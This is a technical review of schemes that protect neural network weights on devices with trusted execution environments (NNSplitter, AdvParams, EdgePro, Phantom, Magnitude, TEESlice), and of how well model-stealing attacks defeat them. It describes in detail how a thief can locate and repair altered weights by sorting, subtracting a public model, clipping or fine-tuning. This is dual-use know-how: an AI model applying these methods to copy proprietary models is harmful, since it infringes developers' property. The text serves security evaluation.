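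The controller helps, but it does not explain most of the gap between 10.00% and 91.35%. With randomly chosen filters, the ResNet-18 needed about 499 altered weights instead of 275 to drop to chance accuracy, while 275 changes scattered over the whole network lowered its accuracy by less than two percentage points. A test with 499 scattered changes would make the comparison cleaner, but the paper doesn't report one. Still, concentrating the changes in a few filters seems to matter more than finding the best filters. One likely reason is that ReLU outputs are never negative, so when the developer raises several weights in one filter, the increases all push its output in the same direction. Scattered changes each shift a different channel slightly.

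### AdvParams: following the gradient

Two years before NNSplitter, *AdvParams* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2021) disabled networks with even fewer changes and a simpler search. It adapted the idea of adversarial examples, changing a few of the network's weights instead of a few pixels in a picture.

The developer feeds in 300 labelled pictures, picks some layers at random and works through them one at a time. At each step, the developer computes the gradient of the loss for every weight in the layer, takes the weight with the largest absolute gradient, and moves it by

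$$\eta = 0.07 \cdot \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right) \cdot (\max W_l - \min W_l),$$

where $W_l$ are the weights of that layer. This is a step of 7% of the layer's range, in the direction that raises the loss. The search stops when the loss passes a threshold, which Xue and colleagues set at 12 or 15. A weight that would leave the layer's range, less a margin of 3% or 5% at each end, stops at the margin, and the search leaves it alone after that. The limit is stricter than NNSplitter's in one respect, because it comes from each layer's own weights.

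Every full step within a layer has the same length, so to a first approximation the step does the most damage when applied to the weight with the largest gradient. Withholding a weight changes it by an amount that depends on the weight itself, so the gradient is a better guide to which weights to alter than to which to withhold.

AdvParams needed 47 changes to cut the accuracy of a ResNet with 850,864 weights from 92.02% to 10.86% on CIFAR-10, and 23 changes to cut a DenseNet's from 91.01% to 10.36% on Fashion-MNIST. On GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs, 48 changes cut the accuracy of an AlexNet with 23.4 million weights from 94.85% to 6.94%. NNSplitter was tested on different networks, so the counts are not strictly comparable. But it makes sense that AdvParams needed fewer changes, because it can alter any weight in a chosen layer, while NNSplitter can alter only those near $c$.

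The developer has to record each change and its position, but this secret is still small. For the ResNet, storing a 20-bit position and a 32-bit value for each of the 47 changes takes about 306 bytes.

Xue and colleagues present this secret as a key for authorised users, who subtract the changes to recover the original model exactly. They consider it an advantage that the method needs no special hardware, but without a TEE the restored model sits in ordinary memory, where any paying customer can copy it. The key therefore protects the model only from people who never received it. To protect the model from the device's owner as well, a TEE would have to hold the key and correct each layer's output, as in NNSplitter.

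### EdgePro: training a network to need a password

*EdgePro* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) builds the secret into training instead of altering the weights afterward. The developer randomly picks some neurons in each layer, 5% in the main experiments, and gives each a fixed secret value between 0 and 1. Each layer also gets a secret scale factor that multiplies its output.

Training then alternates between two halves of the data. For one half, the developer sets the chosen neurons to their secret values, applies the scale factors and trains on the right labels. For the other half, the neurons compute their values normally and the developer trains on random wrong labels. The finished network gives good answers only with the correct neuron values and scale factors.

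A ResNet-18 trained this way reached 87.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the secret values and 11.71% without them. Ordinary training gave 87.28%, only 0.18 percentage points higher. For 11 of the 12 image classifiers that Chen and colleagues tested, customers lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The developer has to train the whole network with the lock in place, so the method can't protect a model that is already trained.

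Using importance scores to choose which neurons to lock made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues compared random selection with five rankings that favoured less important neurons, including one by the size of a neuron's weights and one by how often the neuron was active. Whichever method they used, the ResNet-18 scored between 86.72% and 87.44% with the secret values and between 8.20% and 11.71% without them. Training makes the network depend on whichever neurons the developer picks, so a lock can disable a copy even if those neurons were unimportant to the task beforehand.

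The secret values are vulnerable when the model runs. Chen and colleagues propose encrypting them, but assume an attacker who can read the device's memory at any time. As with encrypted model files, this attacker can read the values once the processor decrypts them for use, so the scheme also needs a TEE or something like it.

An attacker can guess the values if there are very few. With one locked neuron in a LeNet-5, an attacker who knew its layer and the scale factors needed 16 seconds to reach 97.90% accuracy on handwritten digits. The neuron the attacker set was not the one the developer had chosen. With two locked neurons, the same search took over 13 hours. This attacker tried neurons and values one by one. A thief with labelled pictures could probably adjust many values at once by gradient descent, the method that trains the weights, and the growth in search time is little evidence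 of how hard that would be.

*Authority Backdoor* (2025) describes a more recent related method, which trains the network to work only when its input contains a trigger tied to the authorised device's hardware.

### A disabled copy is not necessarily worthless

These accuracy figures all support the claim that the exposed copy fails if a thief runs it unchanged. NNSplitter makes a stronger claim, that the copy is "practically useless". But a thief can repair the copy before using it, so it is worthless only if the repaired version is no better than the black-box baseline. Accuracy measured before any repair cannot establish that.

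There is good reason to doubt the stronger claim. More than 99.997% of the weights in the altered ResNet-18 are correct. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of scheme as adding a table of changes that is almost entirely zeros, which leaves the structure of the original weights largely intact. Li and colleagues also list as a limitation that NNSplitter's exposed weights reveal a great deal. They did not measure how much, because they left NNSplitter out of their attack tests due to how much training it requires. They report high stealing accuracies for Magnitude, but that scheme hides different weights in a different way.

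The tests in AdvParams support the same conclusion. Xue and colleagues gave an attacker the altered model and a full description of the method, but not the key. The attacker repeated the search on the copy, guessed which weights the developer had altered, and subtracted the steps. On CIFAR-10 this raised the accuracy from 10.86% to 62.03%. Xue and colleagues count the result as robust because it is well below the original 92.02%, but the gain of 51 percentage points still makes the copy more useful to an attacker who lacks the key.

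Fine-tuning the same copy on 1,000 labelled pictures did less well, reaching 43.80%. Ren and colleagues got 49.94% by training from scratch on the same number. The networks differ, but on these figures the copy gave the thief no advantage over starting from scratch. The attack may have stopped too soon, since accuracy on Fashion-MNIST rose seven points in the last ten of 100 passes through the data.

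*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a thief could adapt a locked copy to another task without the key. A ResNet-152 trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was locked with either NNSplitter or AdvParams and then fine-tuned on other pictures. The NNSplitter copy, which had scored 10.00% on the digits, reached 93.40% on CIFAR-10 and 86.20% on CIFAR-100. The AdvParams copy reached 91.80% and 87.01%. An unlocked model scored 94.27% and 87.35%, so the locks had almost no effect after fine-tuning. But the network had started from public weights trained on ImageNet, a large picture collection, and a thief might have done just as well by fine-tuning those instead of a stolen copy.

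## Can an attacker find the altered weights and repair them?

To repair an altered copy, a thief has to find the false weights and choose replacements for them. Choosing replacements is easy with NNSplitter, because every altered weight was originally close to zero. In the ResNet-18, setting a false weight of 0.95 to zero removes about 99.9% of that weight's error.

The thief can do slightly better by estimating $c$, the value that the TEE puts back. $c$ comes from the layers' median weights, which the 275 changes barely affect, so anyone who knows the method can compute nearly the same number from the exposed model. The protection therefore depends on hiding the positions of the altered weights. This is an inference from the design, since Zhou and colleagues did not test an attacker who sets suspected weights to zero or to $c$.

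An attacker can look for the altered weights one at a time instead of guessing all their positions at once, which is infeasible because the number of ways to choose 275 weights out of 11.17 million has almost 1,400 digits. The altered weights in a layer are all in the few filters that the controller picked, so finding one narrows the search for the rest. The attacker can also suspect some unaltered weights by mistake. A list of 10,000 suspects would cover less than 0.1% of the network, and an attacker with a few labelled pictures could retrain only those.

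### Clipping the extreme weights

Zhou and colleagues did test one repair that doesn't require the positions. Because the false values tend to be large, an attacker can limit the size of every weight in the exposed model. This is called norm clipping, and it comes from a defence against printed patches that fool image classifiers. The attacker picks a number $t$ between 0 and 1 and moves every weight outside the interval

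$$\big[\,t \min_j w_j,\;\; t \max_j w_j\,\big]$$

to the nearer end of it, where $w_j$ are the exposed weights. As $t$ fell, the accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 first rose, because clipping reduced more of the false weights. Then it fell again, because clipping also cut into the genuine ones. It never reached 50%, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that NNSplitter resists the attack.

However, clipping repairs this damage poorly. Suppose the largest weight in the model is 1.0, a false weight is 0.95 and $t$ is 0.3. Clipping lowers the false weight to 0.3, but its true value was close to zero, so about a third of the error remains. Clipping also shrinks every genuine weight above 0.3. The attack uses one interval for the whole model, so in a layer whose genuine weights all lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the clipped false weight would still be at least three times as large as any of them. Using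 a separate limit for each layer, or setting the outliers to zero, would probably work better, and neither requires extra information.

A copy that scores below 50% may still be useful to an attacker. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, the black-box baseline for ResNet-18 was below 20% on both datasets, so a clipped copy could score well above that baseline without reaching 50%.

Zhou and colleagues also consider an attacker who uses gradients to find the false weights. They argue that this is harder with NNSplitter because it optimises the false values together, whereas a greedy search changes one weight at a time. The argument has some merit, because the attacker who partly repaired an AdvParams copy did so by repeating the developer's greedy search, and NNSplitter has no such simple sequence to repeat. But a false weight that does a lot of damage may still have a suspiciously large gradient,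 however the developer found it, and Zhou and colleagues give no experiment that rules this out.

### Sorting the weights

A thief may be able to find the false weights just by sorting. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *GroupCover*, identified a weakness that existing schemes for altering weights share, which they call the "fragility of randomness". It allowed an attacker to recover about 97% of the secret model. Zheng, Li and Ding (2026), in *MirageNet*, outline how the attack works when a developer has altered only some of the weights:

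1. The attacker sorts the exposed weights by value. In an ordinary trained network, the sorted values form a smooth curve.
2. The attacker looks for places where the curve is not smooth. Altered weights tend to bunch together there in clusters.
3. The attacker retrains only the weights in those clusters, since the others are already correct.

The clusters probably come from the way developers choose the false values. NNSplitter's optimisation raises the loss as far as it can, and the most harmful value for a weight is often the most extreme one allowed. Several false weights could then equal exactly 95% of the model's largest weight, while genuine weights are rarely so close together. Suppose the largest genuine weights in a layer are 0.61, 0.48 and 0.44, and ten false weights are 0.95. The sorted curve then jumps by 0.34 and ends in a flat step. AdvParams has a similar limit. A limit that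 hides false values from a simple range check can therefore make them easier to find by sorting.

Retraining only the weights an attacker suspects were altered makes good use of a small dataset, because there are few values to learn. But in PrivDNN, Ren and colleagues got better copies by training all the weights instead of just the missing ones. An attacker might therefore do best to repair the suspected weights first and then train the whole network.

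*DistShield* describes an attack that uses the same clusters but takes even less effort. It recovered over 97% of the original model's performance without any queries or training. For a ResNet-18 with an accuracy of 93.07%, that would mean about 90%. Without training, an attacker can't learn the replacement values from labelled pictures, but zero is the obvious choice when all the altered weights began near zero. The result therefore fits the argument that finding the altered weights is most of the attacker's work. However, the 97% figure is for existing schemes as a group, not for NNSplitter alone.

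Zheng and colleagues single out NNSplitter, arguing that an attacker who identified its altered weights could build a near-perfect copy of the model because almost all the other weights are correct. But their published comparison of attack results does not include NNSplitter, so this argument too is based on the design rather than on test results.

The comparison does include Magnitude and GroupCover. Zheng and colleagues tested AlexNet, two ResNets and a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Their attacker knew how each defence worked and had a public model and up to 10% of the training data. The surrogate's accuracy averaged 2.60 times the black-box baseline with no protection, 2.44 times with Magnitude and 1.14 times with GroupCover.

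These figures warrant some caution. The *MirageNet* preprint is plainly unfinished, since its abstract still contains an instruction to replace the stated speed advantage with the real number. Zheng and colleagues also report 0.56 times the black-box baseline for ConvShatter, the defence they propose. A result this far below the baseline is a sign of a poor attack, as it was for the lowest PrivDNN scores.

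### Making the false weights look normal

Altering every weight can defeat sorting, because it leaves no small group of false weights to find. GroupCover combines the weights so that they conceal one another. Its designers report protection comparable to the black-box baseline, with an overhead of 19%. In *LoRO*, Xiong, Sun and colleagues also found a statistical weakness in earlier schemes, so they masked all the weights of a language model.

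DistShield, two of whose three designers also worked on LoRO, alters only 0.013% of the weights, which would be about 1,450 in a ResNet-18. It tries to hide them better by giving them values that preserve the overall distribution of weights. *DistShield* reports a tenfold drop in the accuracy of model stealing and an 11% increase in computation time in the TEE.

An attack that looks for clusters ought to fail against a scheme designed to avoid them. A harder test would use an attacker who knows how DistShield works and looks for something else. The abstract reports the tenfold drop but does not specify whether the attacker had adapted to DistShield.

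An attacker can look for many other signs of alteration, because sorting ignores each weight's position. Swapping weights is the simplest way to preserve their distribution. The example below shows four weights each from a public model and a victim model that a developer fine-tuned from it. The developer swaps the victim model's first and last weights to hide their true values.

| Public model | Victim model | Exposed model | Exposed minus public |
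|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.01 | −0.51 |
| −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.02 |
| 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The exposed model has exactly the same four values as the victim model, so no test of the distribution can tell them apart. But subtracting the public model shows which two weights are false. The public model also supplies replacements, 0.52 and 0.02, which are wrong by only 0.02 and 0.01. DistShield generates new values and may not swap weights, but the same subtraction would reveal any false value that is far from the public one.

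A developer could avoid this by keeping each false value about as close to the public one as fine-tuning normally leaves it. But this would limit the damage each altered weight can do, so the developer would probably have to alter many more weights and store many more corrections in the TEE.

Attackers have used public models successfully against schemes that alter all the weights. *Game of Arrows* (2025) introduces an attack called ArrowMatch, which compares the directions of weight vectors. A vector here is a list of weights, such as a row of a layer's table. Multiplying the row by a secret number changes every weight in it but not the row's direction. The usual measure of how closely two rows $u$ and $v$ agree in direction is the cosine similarity,

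$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way. If the public row is (3, 4) and the victim model's row is (3.1, 3.9), their similarity is 0.9996. If the developer multiplies the victim's row by 5, the exposed row is (15.5, 19.5), which looks very different but has the same similarity to the public row. Shuffling the rows doesn't help much either, because the thief can match each one to the public row with the closest direction.

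ArrowMatch recovered private weights with over 98% accuracy across four language models and seven datasets. It broke every existing lightweight scheme tested, with results similar to those for an unprotected model. Those schemes disguise whole rows, so the result doesn't directly measure how well a thief could find a few hundred altered weights. Finding them should, if anything, be easier, because nearly all the other weights are undisguised and the thief can compare them with the public model.

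All these comparisons need a public model that resembles the victim model. If a developer trains a network from scratch, starting with secret random weights, the thief has no similar model to compare it with, and preserving the distribution could be much more useful. But most developers start from public models, and a thief with a suitable public model can use it to find false weights and replace them.

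### Hiding the real layers among decoys

*Phantom* (Bai, Chowdhuryy et al., 2025) leaves all the original weights unchanged and adds false layers to the network. The fast processor computes both the real and the false layers, and the TEE uses a secret key to select the correct results. If someone runs the network without the key, the false layers contribute to the answer. The developer trains these layers to make that answer as wrong as possible.

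Phantom chooses where to put the false layers by testing how well an attack can repair the damage at each position. For each layer of the network, the developer makes a test copy, adds a single false layer after that layer, and trains the false layer to do damage. The developer then attacks each copy by fine-tuning it on 10% of the training data. If the repaired copy has an accuracy of $A$, the position's score is $1/A$, so a higher score means a less successful repair. The main version adds false layers only after the three highest-scoring layers.

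This measure is closer to what a defender needs than magnitude or a gradient, because it shows how well the damage survives a repair. But it covers only one kind of repair, in which the thief keeps the false layer and tries to train it into something useful.

Phantom does very well against that kind of repair. Bai and colleagues tested AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, another collection of pictures in ten classes. After fine-tuning on 10% of the training data, the copies with false layers at the top three positions averaged 8.49% or 9.23% accuracy, depending on the learning rate (the size of the training steps). Guessing would give 7% on average. Training from random weights on the same data gave 51.32%, so a thief would do much better to start from scratch than to fine-tune the exposed network with its false layers in place.

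Bai and colleagues also report that model stealing reached only 6.99% accuracy after 30,000 queries, but this result is less convincing. They describe the adversary as querying the model without the key, which would explain the low accuracy, since the answers would be wrong. An attacker who buys a device can query the working model, and a surrogate that starts from a public model and learns from 30,000 correct answers should do better than guessing.

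A thief who knows how Phantom works would try to remove the false layers before doing any training. Bai and colleagues consider only a blind search for these layers. They count about 43 trillion possible arrangements of 18 false layers among 36 real ones. Testing one takes 129 milliseconds, so testing them all would take about 175,000 years.

The calculation assumes that the false layers look exactly like real ones, but Bai and colleagues report no test of whether a thief can tell them apart. A thief probably could, because the victim models in their experiments began as public models trained on ImageNet. The thief could compare each exposed layer with the layers of the public model, where only the real layers should have close counterparts. This would take a few thousand comparisons at most. Some false layers may even have the wrong shape, because Phantom can add layers with five-by-five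 kernels, which a standard ResNet-18 does not have. A thief who removed all the false layers would have every original weight exactly as the developer trained it.

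## How much of the model can be recovered by fine-tuning from the exposed weights?

Magnitude shields the largest 1% of the weights and leaves the rest unaltered, so a thief only has to fill in the missing ones. Zhang and colleagues replaced them with weights from a public model and then trained the copy on at most a few hundred labelled images. Their copy of a ResNet-18 reached 74.84% accuracy on CIFAR-100, much closer to the white-box baseline of 81.63% than to the black-box baseline of 15.41%.

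### How the attacker fills the gaps

The attacker downloads a public model with the same or an equivalent architecture and replaces its weights with the victim's exposed weights wherever they are available. For a ResNet-18, only about 110,000 of the public weights remain. The attacker then trains this model on images that the victim model has labelled, using the published code of Knockoff Nets, a standard model-stealing method. The training uses fewer than 500 images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and fewer than 200 for UTKFace.

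Magnitude also keeps the ReLU steps in the TEE, but this does not hinder the thief, because ReLU has no weights and anyone can apply it.

The public weights are good replacements because fine-tuning usually changes a weight only a little. Write a weight of the victim model as

$$w = w_{\text{public}} + \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the change that private training made. A thief who leaves the gap at zero makes an error of $w$, and one who uses the public value makes an error of only $\delta$. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.80 to 0.83, the two errors are 0.83 and 0.03. A weight that is large in the victim model was probably large in the public model too, so Magnitude tends to withhold weights for which the thief already has a good substitute.

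The last layer is an exception because the public model has no matching weights for it, since a model trained on ImageNet normally has 1,000 outputs and a CIFAR-100 classifier has 100. But Magnitude exposes 99% of the last layer too, so the thief only has to learn the remaining 1%. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy only after training, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from the public weights and how much from the labelled pictures.

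### What the attacker recovered

The table shows the results for Magnitude at its recommended setting of 1%. The last column, calculated from the published accuracies, is the share of the gap between the black-box and white-box baselines that the attacker closed. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, it is (74.84 − 15.41) / (81.63 − 15.41), or 90%.

| Model | Dataset | Nothing shielded | Largest 1% shielded | Everything shielded | Gap closed |
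|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 83.72% | 65.97% | 24.38% | 70% |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-100 | 56.60% | 47.86% | 10.68% | 81% |
| AlexNet | STL10 | 76.55% | 73.67% | 15.26% | 95% |
| AlexNet | UTKFace | 90.01% | 86.65% | 48.62% | 92% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 95.91% | 89.92% | 19.88% | 92% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 81.63% | 74.84% | 15.41% | 90% |
| ResNet-18 | STL10 | 87.45% | 77.08% | 21.66% | 84% |
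| ResNet-18 | UTKFace | 90.78% | 64.99% | 45.41% | 43% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 92.95% | 87.35% | 14.62% | 93% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | 72.78% | 68.82% | 10.93% | 94% |
| VGG-16 | STL10 | 90.03% | 84.33% | 18.97% | 92% |
| VGG-16 | UTKFace | 91.51% | 90.28% | 45.46% | 97% |

The attacker closed 85% of the gap on average, and at least 70% in 11 of the 12 cases. Zhang and colleagues report the results as multiples of the black-box baseline, averaging 3.91 for Magnitude and 4.28 for an unprotected model. Magnitude therefore removed only about a tenth of the attacker's gain over the baseline, a similar share to that in *MirageNet*.

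Besides accuracy, Zhang and colleagues measured fidelity, the share of test pictures on which the copy and the victim model give the same answer, right or wrong. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, fidelity was 81.29% for the copy made with Magnitude and 15.49% for the black-box copy, made with everything shielded. They also used the copies to make adversarial examples. All of those made with the Magnitude copy fooled the victim model, compared with 25.98% of those made with the black-box copy. An attacker who wants to trick a face-recognition app may therefore not need a perfect copy of its model.

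### Whole layers did about as well

Magnitude was one of five schemes in the benchmark, each representing a different way of dividing a network between the TEE and a graphics processor. The multiples below are averages over the same 12 cases.

| Scheme | What the TEE holds | Model stealing | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | Last layer | 3.92× | 1.28× |
| Serdab | First four layers | 4.03× | 1.34× |
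| Magnitude | Largest 1% of weights, ReLU steps | 3.91× | 1.25× |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers | 3.76× | 1.16× |
| ShadowNet | ReLU steps | 4.28× | 1.39× |
| No shield | Nothing | 4.28× | 1.39× |

Shielding individual weights throughout the network protected it against stealing no better than shielding the last layer, which is much simpler to implement. SOTER did slightly better, but it keeps far more of the network in the TEE and multiplies the exposed layers by secret numbers.

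ShadowNet did not reduce the averages. It exposes every convolutional layer but disguises the filters by adding random masks and shuffling their order. Several filters share each mask, and the masks are among the exposed filters. The attacker subtracted the filters in pairs, and whenever two had the same mask, it cancelled out. These differences were easy to recognise because the masks vary about 100 times as much as the genuine weights. The attacker then put each recovered filter in the position of the most similar filter in the public model, and got more than 95% of the positions right.

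### How much a developer would have to shield

Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack on Magnitude with larger shares of the weights in the TEE, including 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. For each case, they looked for the smallest share that brought the attacker down to about the black-box baseline. They report this minimum as a share of all the network's multiplications and additions.

On average, the TEE had to do 90.60% of the computation. The lowest figure was 61.48%, for ResNet-18 on UTKFace, and in six of the 12 cases it was 100%. The tested shares were fairly far apart, so the true thresholds may be somewhat lower. But even if the TEE does only 61.48% of the computation, most of the reason for dividing the model is gone.

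The threshold is also hard to predict. For AlexNet, with the same method, it was 71.82% on UTKFace and 100% on STL10. A developer would have to run the attack on each new model to find out how much to shield, and a better attack could later raise the threshold.

### A low baseline and two failed attacks

The multiples are less reliable than the accuracies because the black-box baseline looks too low. It was 14.62% for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, even though the attacker had a public model to start from. Ren and colleagues reached 49.94% on CIFAR-10 by training a network from scratch on 1,000 pictures. That is at least twice as many pictures as the black-box attacker had, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference, and a more careful attacker could likely do better.

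With a baseline of 49.94%, the multiple for Magnitude in this case would fall from 6.0 to 1.7. The thief would still gain 37 percentage points from the exposed weights, so the main finding holds. Better training would probably also help the thief who has the exposed weights.

Zhang and colleagues also tested ResNet-34 and VGG-19. Two of the ResNet-34 results favour Magnitude, because the attacker's score was close to the black-box baseline. The attacker reached 14.31% on CIFAR-10, compared with a baseline of 12.07%, and 45.87% on UTKFace, compared with 46.16%.

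These results look more like failed attacks than successful defences. On the harder CIFAR-100, the same attack on the same network reached 74.68%. Serdab's score for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 was also unusually low, at 30.88%, although Serdab shields a different part of the network. Two unrelated shields are unlikely to work so well on the same combination by chance, so the attacker's training may have gone wrong in both cases. A real attacker would notice an accuracy of 14% on the labelled pictures and try again with smaller training steps.

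The journal version of the study, by an overlapping team (Li and colleagues), combined all 20 cases. The average for Magnitude was 3.85 times the baseline, compared with 4.57 times for an unprotected model. The share of computation needed to reach the baseline fell to 82.18%, mainly because of the two odd ResNet-34 cases.

### Membership inference

The exposed weights also leaked information about the training data. To test this, Zhang and colleagues divided each dataset into four parts. They trained the victim model on one part and held out another for examples the model had not seen. The attacker used the other two parts to train a classifier that predicts whether an example was in the victim's training data, so this attacker had far more data than the one who stole the models.

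The victim models had largely memorised their training pictures, which makes the attack easier. The ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100 correctly classified 99.99% of its training pictures but only 61.69% of new ones.

Against unprotected models, the attacker was right 69.6% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Magnitude lowered this to 62.3%, removing a little over a third of the attacker's advantage over guessing. The results ranged from 52.67% for AlexNet on CIFAR-10 to 71.31% for the same network on CIFAR-100. In three cases the attack did slightly better against Magnitude than against no shield, which is probably noise.

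Shielding by magnitude had looked much stronger in *SelTZ*, whose attacker did not repair the model first.

Reaching the black-box baseline took less shielding for membership inference than for model stealing. Shielding the largest weights required running 56.05% of the computation in the TEE on average, while shielding whole layers, starting from the output, required only 16.51%. For membership inference, a weight's position in the network seems to matter more than its size.

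The black-box baseline of 50% shows only that this particular attack learned nothing from the labels. A better attack might learn something.

### NNSplitter's fine-tuning test

NNSplitter did much better in its own fine-tuning test. Zhou and colleagues gave the attacker an altered VGG-11 and between 1% and 10% of the original training data, and repeated the attack five times for each amount. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 data, or 5,000 images, fine-tuning raised the accuracy from 10.78% to 48.75%, compared with 92.39% for the original model.

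They also compared NNSplitter with simpler ways of altering the same network. Altering only the last layer lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. Altering only the first layer did as much initial damage as NNSplitter, but fine-tuning undid it. Resetting the 5,504 numbers that rescale and shift values between layers cut accuracy to 13.77%, but fine-tuning brought it back to 59.15%. NNSplitter altered only 876 weights and withstood fine-tuning better than any of these, which supports the choice to spread the changes over many layers.

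Both tests below used CIFAR-10, but the two attackers had such different starting points that the results don't show that NNSplitter protects a model better than Magnitude.

| | Attack on Magnitude | Attack on NNSplitter |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-18 | VGG-11 |
| Shielded weights | Largest 1%, withheld | 876 weights (0.003%), altered |
| Starting value of those weights in the copy | The public model's value | The false value |
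| Labelled pictures | Fewer than 500 | 5,000 |
| Original accuracy | 95.91% | 92.39% |
| Accuracy after the attack | 89.92% | 48.75% |

The attacker on Magnitude recovered far more of the model with less than a tenth as many pictures, most likely because of the starting values. When public weights take the place of the shielded ones, the copy is close to a working network before training begins, and a few hundred pictures are enough to adjust it.

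The attacker against NNSplitter began with a network that the developer had optimised to give wrong answers. Fine-tuning usually takes small steps, to preserve what the network has learned. But a false weight of 0.95 has to move almost to zero, and until it does, it distorts the gradients used to update the other weights. Larger steps would move it faster but would also damage the correct weights.

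### The missing comparison

Zhou and colleagues compare the 48.75% with the original 92.39%. This shows how much worse the thief's copy is than the real model, but not whether the stolen weights were of any use. To find that out, one has to train on the same data without them. If $A(W, D)$ is the accuracy after training on the data $D$ from the starting weights $W$, the value of the exposed weights to the thief is

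$$G = A(W_{\text{exposed}}, D) - \max\{A(W_{\text{public}}, D),\; A(W_{\text{random}}, D)\}.$$

The second term is the best the thief could do without stealing anything. It covers starting from a public model and starting from random weights, because either could work better. A good shield brings $G$ close to zero, and a value well below zero suggests a poor attack.

For Magnitude, the public-model figure comes from the black-box baseline. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the difference is 89.92 − 19.88, or about 70 percentage points. If a better baseline reached 50%, the difference would still be about 40 points.

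Ren and colleagues' network trained from scratch used a fifth as many pictures as the repaired NNSplitter copy and did slightly better. This suggests that $G$ was zero or less for NNSplitter, so the thief could probably have done at least as well without the stolen copy. It is only a loose comparison, because the networks and training methods differ.

That could mean that NNSplitter makes the exposed weights worthless, or that plain fine-tuning is a bad way to use them. The second explanation is more plausible, because more than 99.99% of the exposed weights are correct. In a convincing test, the attacker would look for the false weights, replace them and fine-tune the model. The result would be compared with a public model fine-tuned on the same 5,000 pictures.

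### Why hiding a few weights leaves so much exposed

Zhang and colleagues blame the order of steps in the schemes they tested, all of which start with a finished private model and then choose which parts to hide. By then, training on private data has changed weights throughout the network. If every weight has changed by its own amount $\delta$, hiding 1% of the weights leaves 99% of the changes exposed, however important the hidden weights are to the output.

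This explains why the TEE had to run so much of the computation before the attack failed. It also explains why such different schemes got similar scores, since each exposes most of the changes.

The experiments do not rule out that a small set of weights contains most of the useful private information and that magnitude is a poor way to find those weights. TensorShield takes this view and looks for a better score. Zhang and colleagues instead stopped trying to sort the weights after training.

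### TEESlice: private training only inside the shield

In their own scheme, TEESlice, the developer takes a public model as a fixed backbone, adds small parts called slices, and trains only the slices on private data. The slices go into the TEE and the backbone's weights stay outside, so a thief who copies the exposed weights gets only the public model.

The slices connect layers of the backbone that are close together, and each is 18 times smaller than the layer it feeds into. The developer builds the model in three stages:

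1. The developer adds slices between all pairs of layers that are less than three apart. Each slice has a scale factor $\alpha$, which multiplies its output. Training adjusts the slices and the scale factors together, with a penalty for complexity.
2. The developer deletes every slice whose $\alpha$ is below a starting threshold.
3. The developer measures the accuracy. If it is more than 99% of what an ordinary private model achieves, the developer deletes the slices with the smallest $\alpha$. Either way, the developer then trains the model further and repeats this stage for a set number of rounds.

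The scale factor in TEESlice is an importance score. The developer deletes slices with low scores, whereas Magnitude leaves private weights with low scores exposed. A bad score in TEESlice can therefore reduce the model's accuracy or increase the computation needed to run it, but it does not expose private weights.

An earlier scheme, eNNclave, also used a public backbone but trained only the last part of the network on private data. When Zhang and colleagues tested it, accuracy fell by 34% on average. The slices avoid most of this loss because they can adjust the values at many points in the network.

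### How well TEESlice works

For model stealing, the attacker's accuracy against TEESlice averaged 1.23 times the black-box baseline, and membership inference was no better than guessing. The TEE did 0.34% to 12.48% of the computation, with an average of 4.95%. These shares are relative to the original victim model, so they are smallest for VGG-16, a large network.

The individual results vary widely around the average of 1.23. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the attacker reached 30.87% against TEESlice and 14.62% in the black-box baseline. In eight of the 12 cases, the attacker's result against TEESlice was more than one percentage point above the baseline, the margin TensorShield's designers suggest. But the exposed weights are all public, so they can't leak private information. The differences more likely come from training, since the attacker trains a different network in each case.

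Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers with up to 30,000 labelled pictures and various network architectures, and found no statistically significant difference between TEESlice and full shielding. A one-point margin therefore seems smaller than the uncertainty in these measurements.

The paying customer's average relative loss of accuracy was 0.34%, leaving out AlexNet, which gained accuracy because its backbone was the stronger ResNet-18. The worst case was ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell from 79.94% to 76.79% in a separate comparison. This relative loss of almost 4% exceeds the 1% that the pruning method is supposed to allow.

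On a desktop computer with Intel SGX, a ResNet-18 processed about 8 pictures per second when run entirely inside the TEE, 47 to 65 with TEESlice, and 289 on an unprotected graphics processor. The paper reports an average speedup of 18 times over full shielding, but part of this comes from replacing VGG-16 with a smaller backbone. For ResNet-18 alone, the speedup was 6 to 8.5 times.

### What TEESlice asks of the developer

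The slices are secret only if the graphics processor never sees the values that go into and come out of them. Otherwise the attacker could use those values to work out or imitate the slices. TEESlice therefore adds a random mask $r$ to the input $h$ of each backbone layer $g$ before sending it out of the TEE. Because the layer is linear, the TEE can remove the mask's effect afterward:

$$g(h + r) - g(r) = g(h).$$

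Each mask is safe to use only once, and computing $g(r)$ takes as much work as running the layer normally. The TEE can do this in advance, or the developer can do it elsewhere and send the results to the device. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the first option adds a lot of computation and the second a lot of communication. The 4.95% figure doesn't include this added computation or communication.

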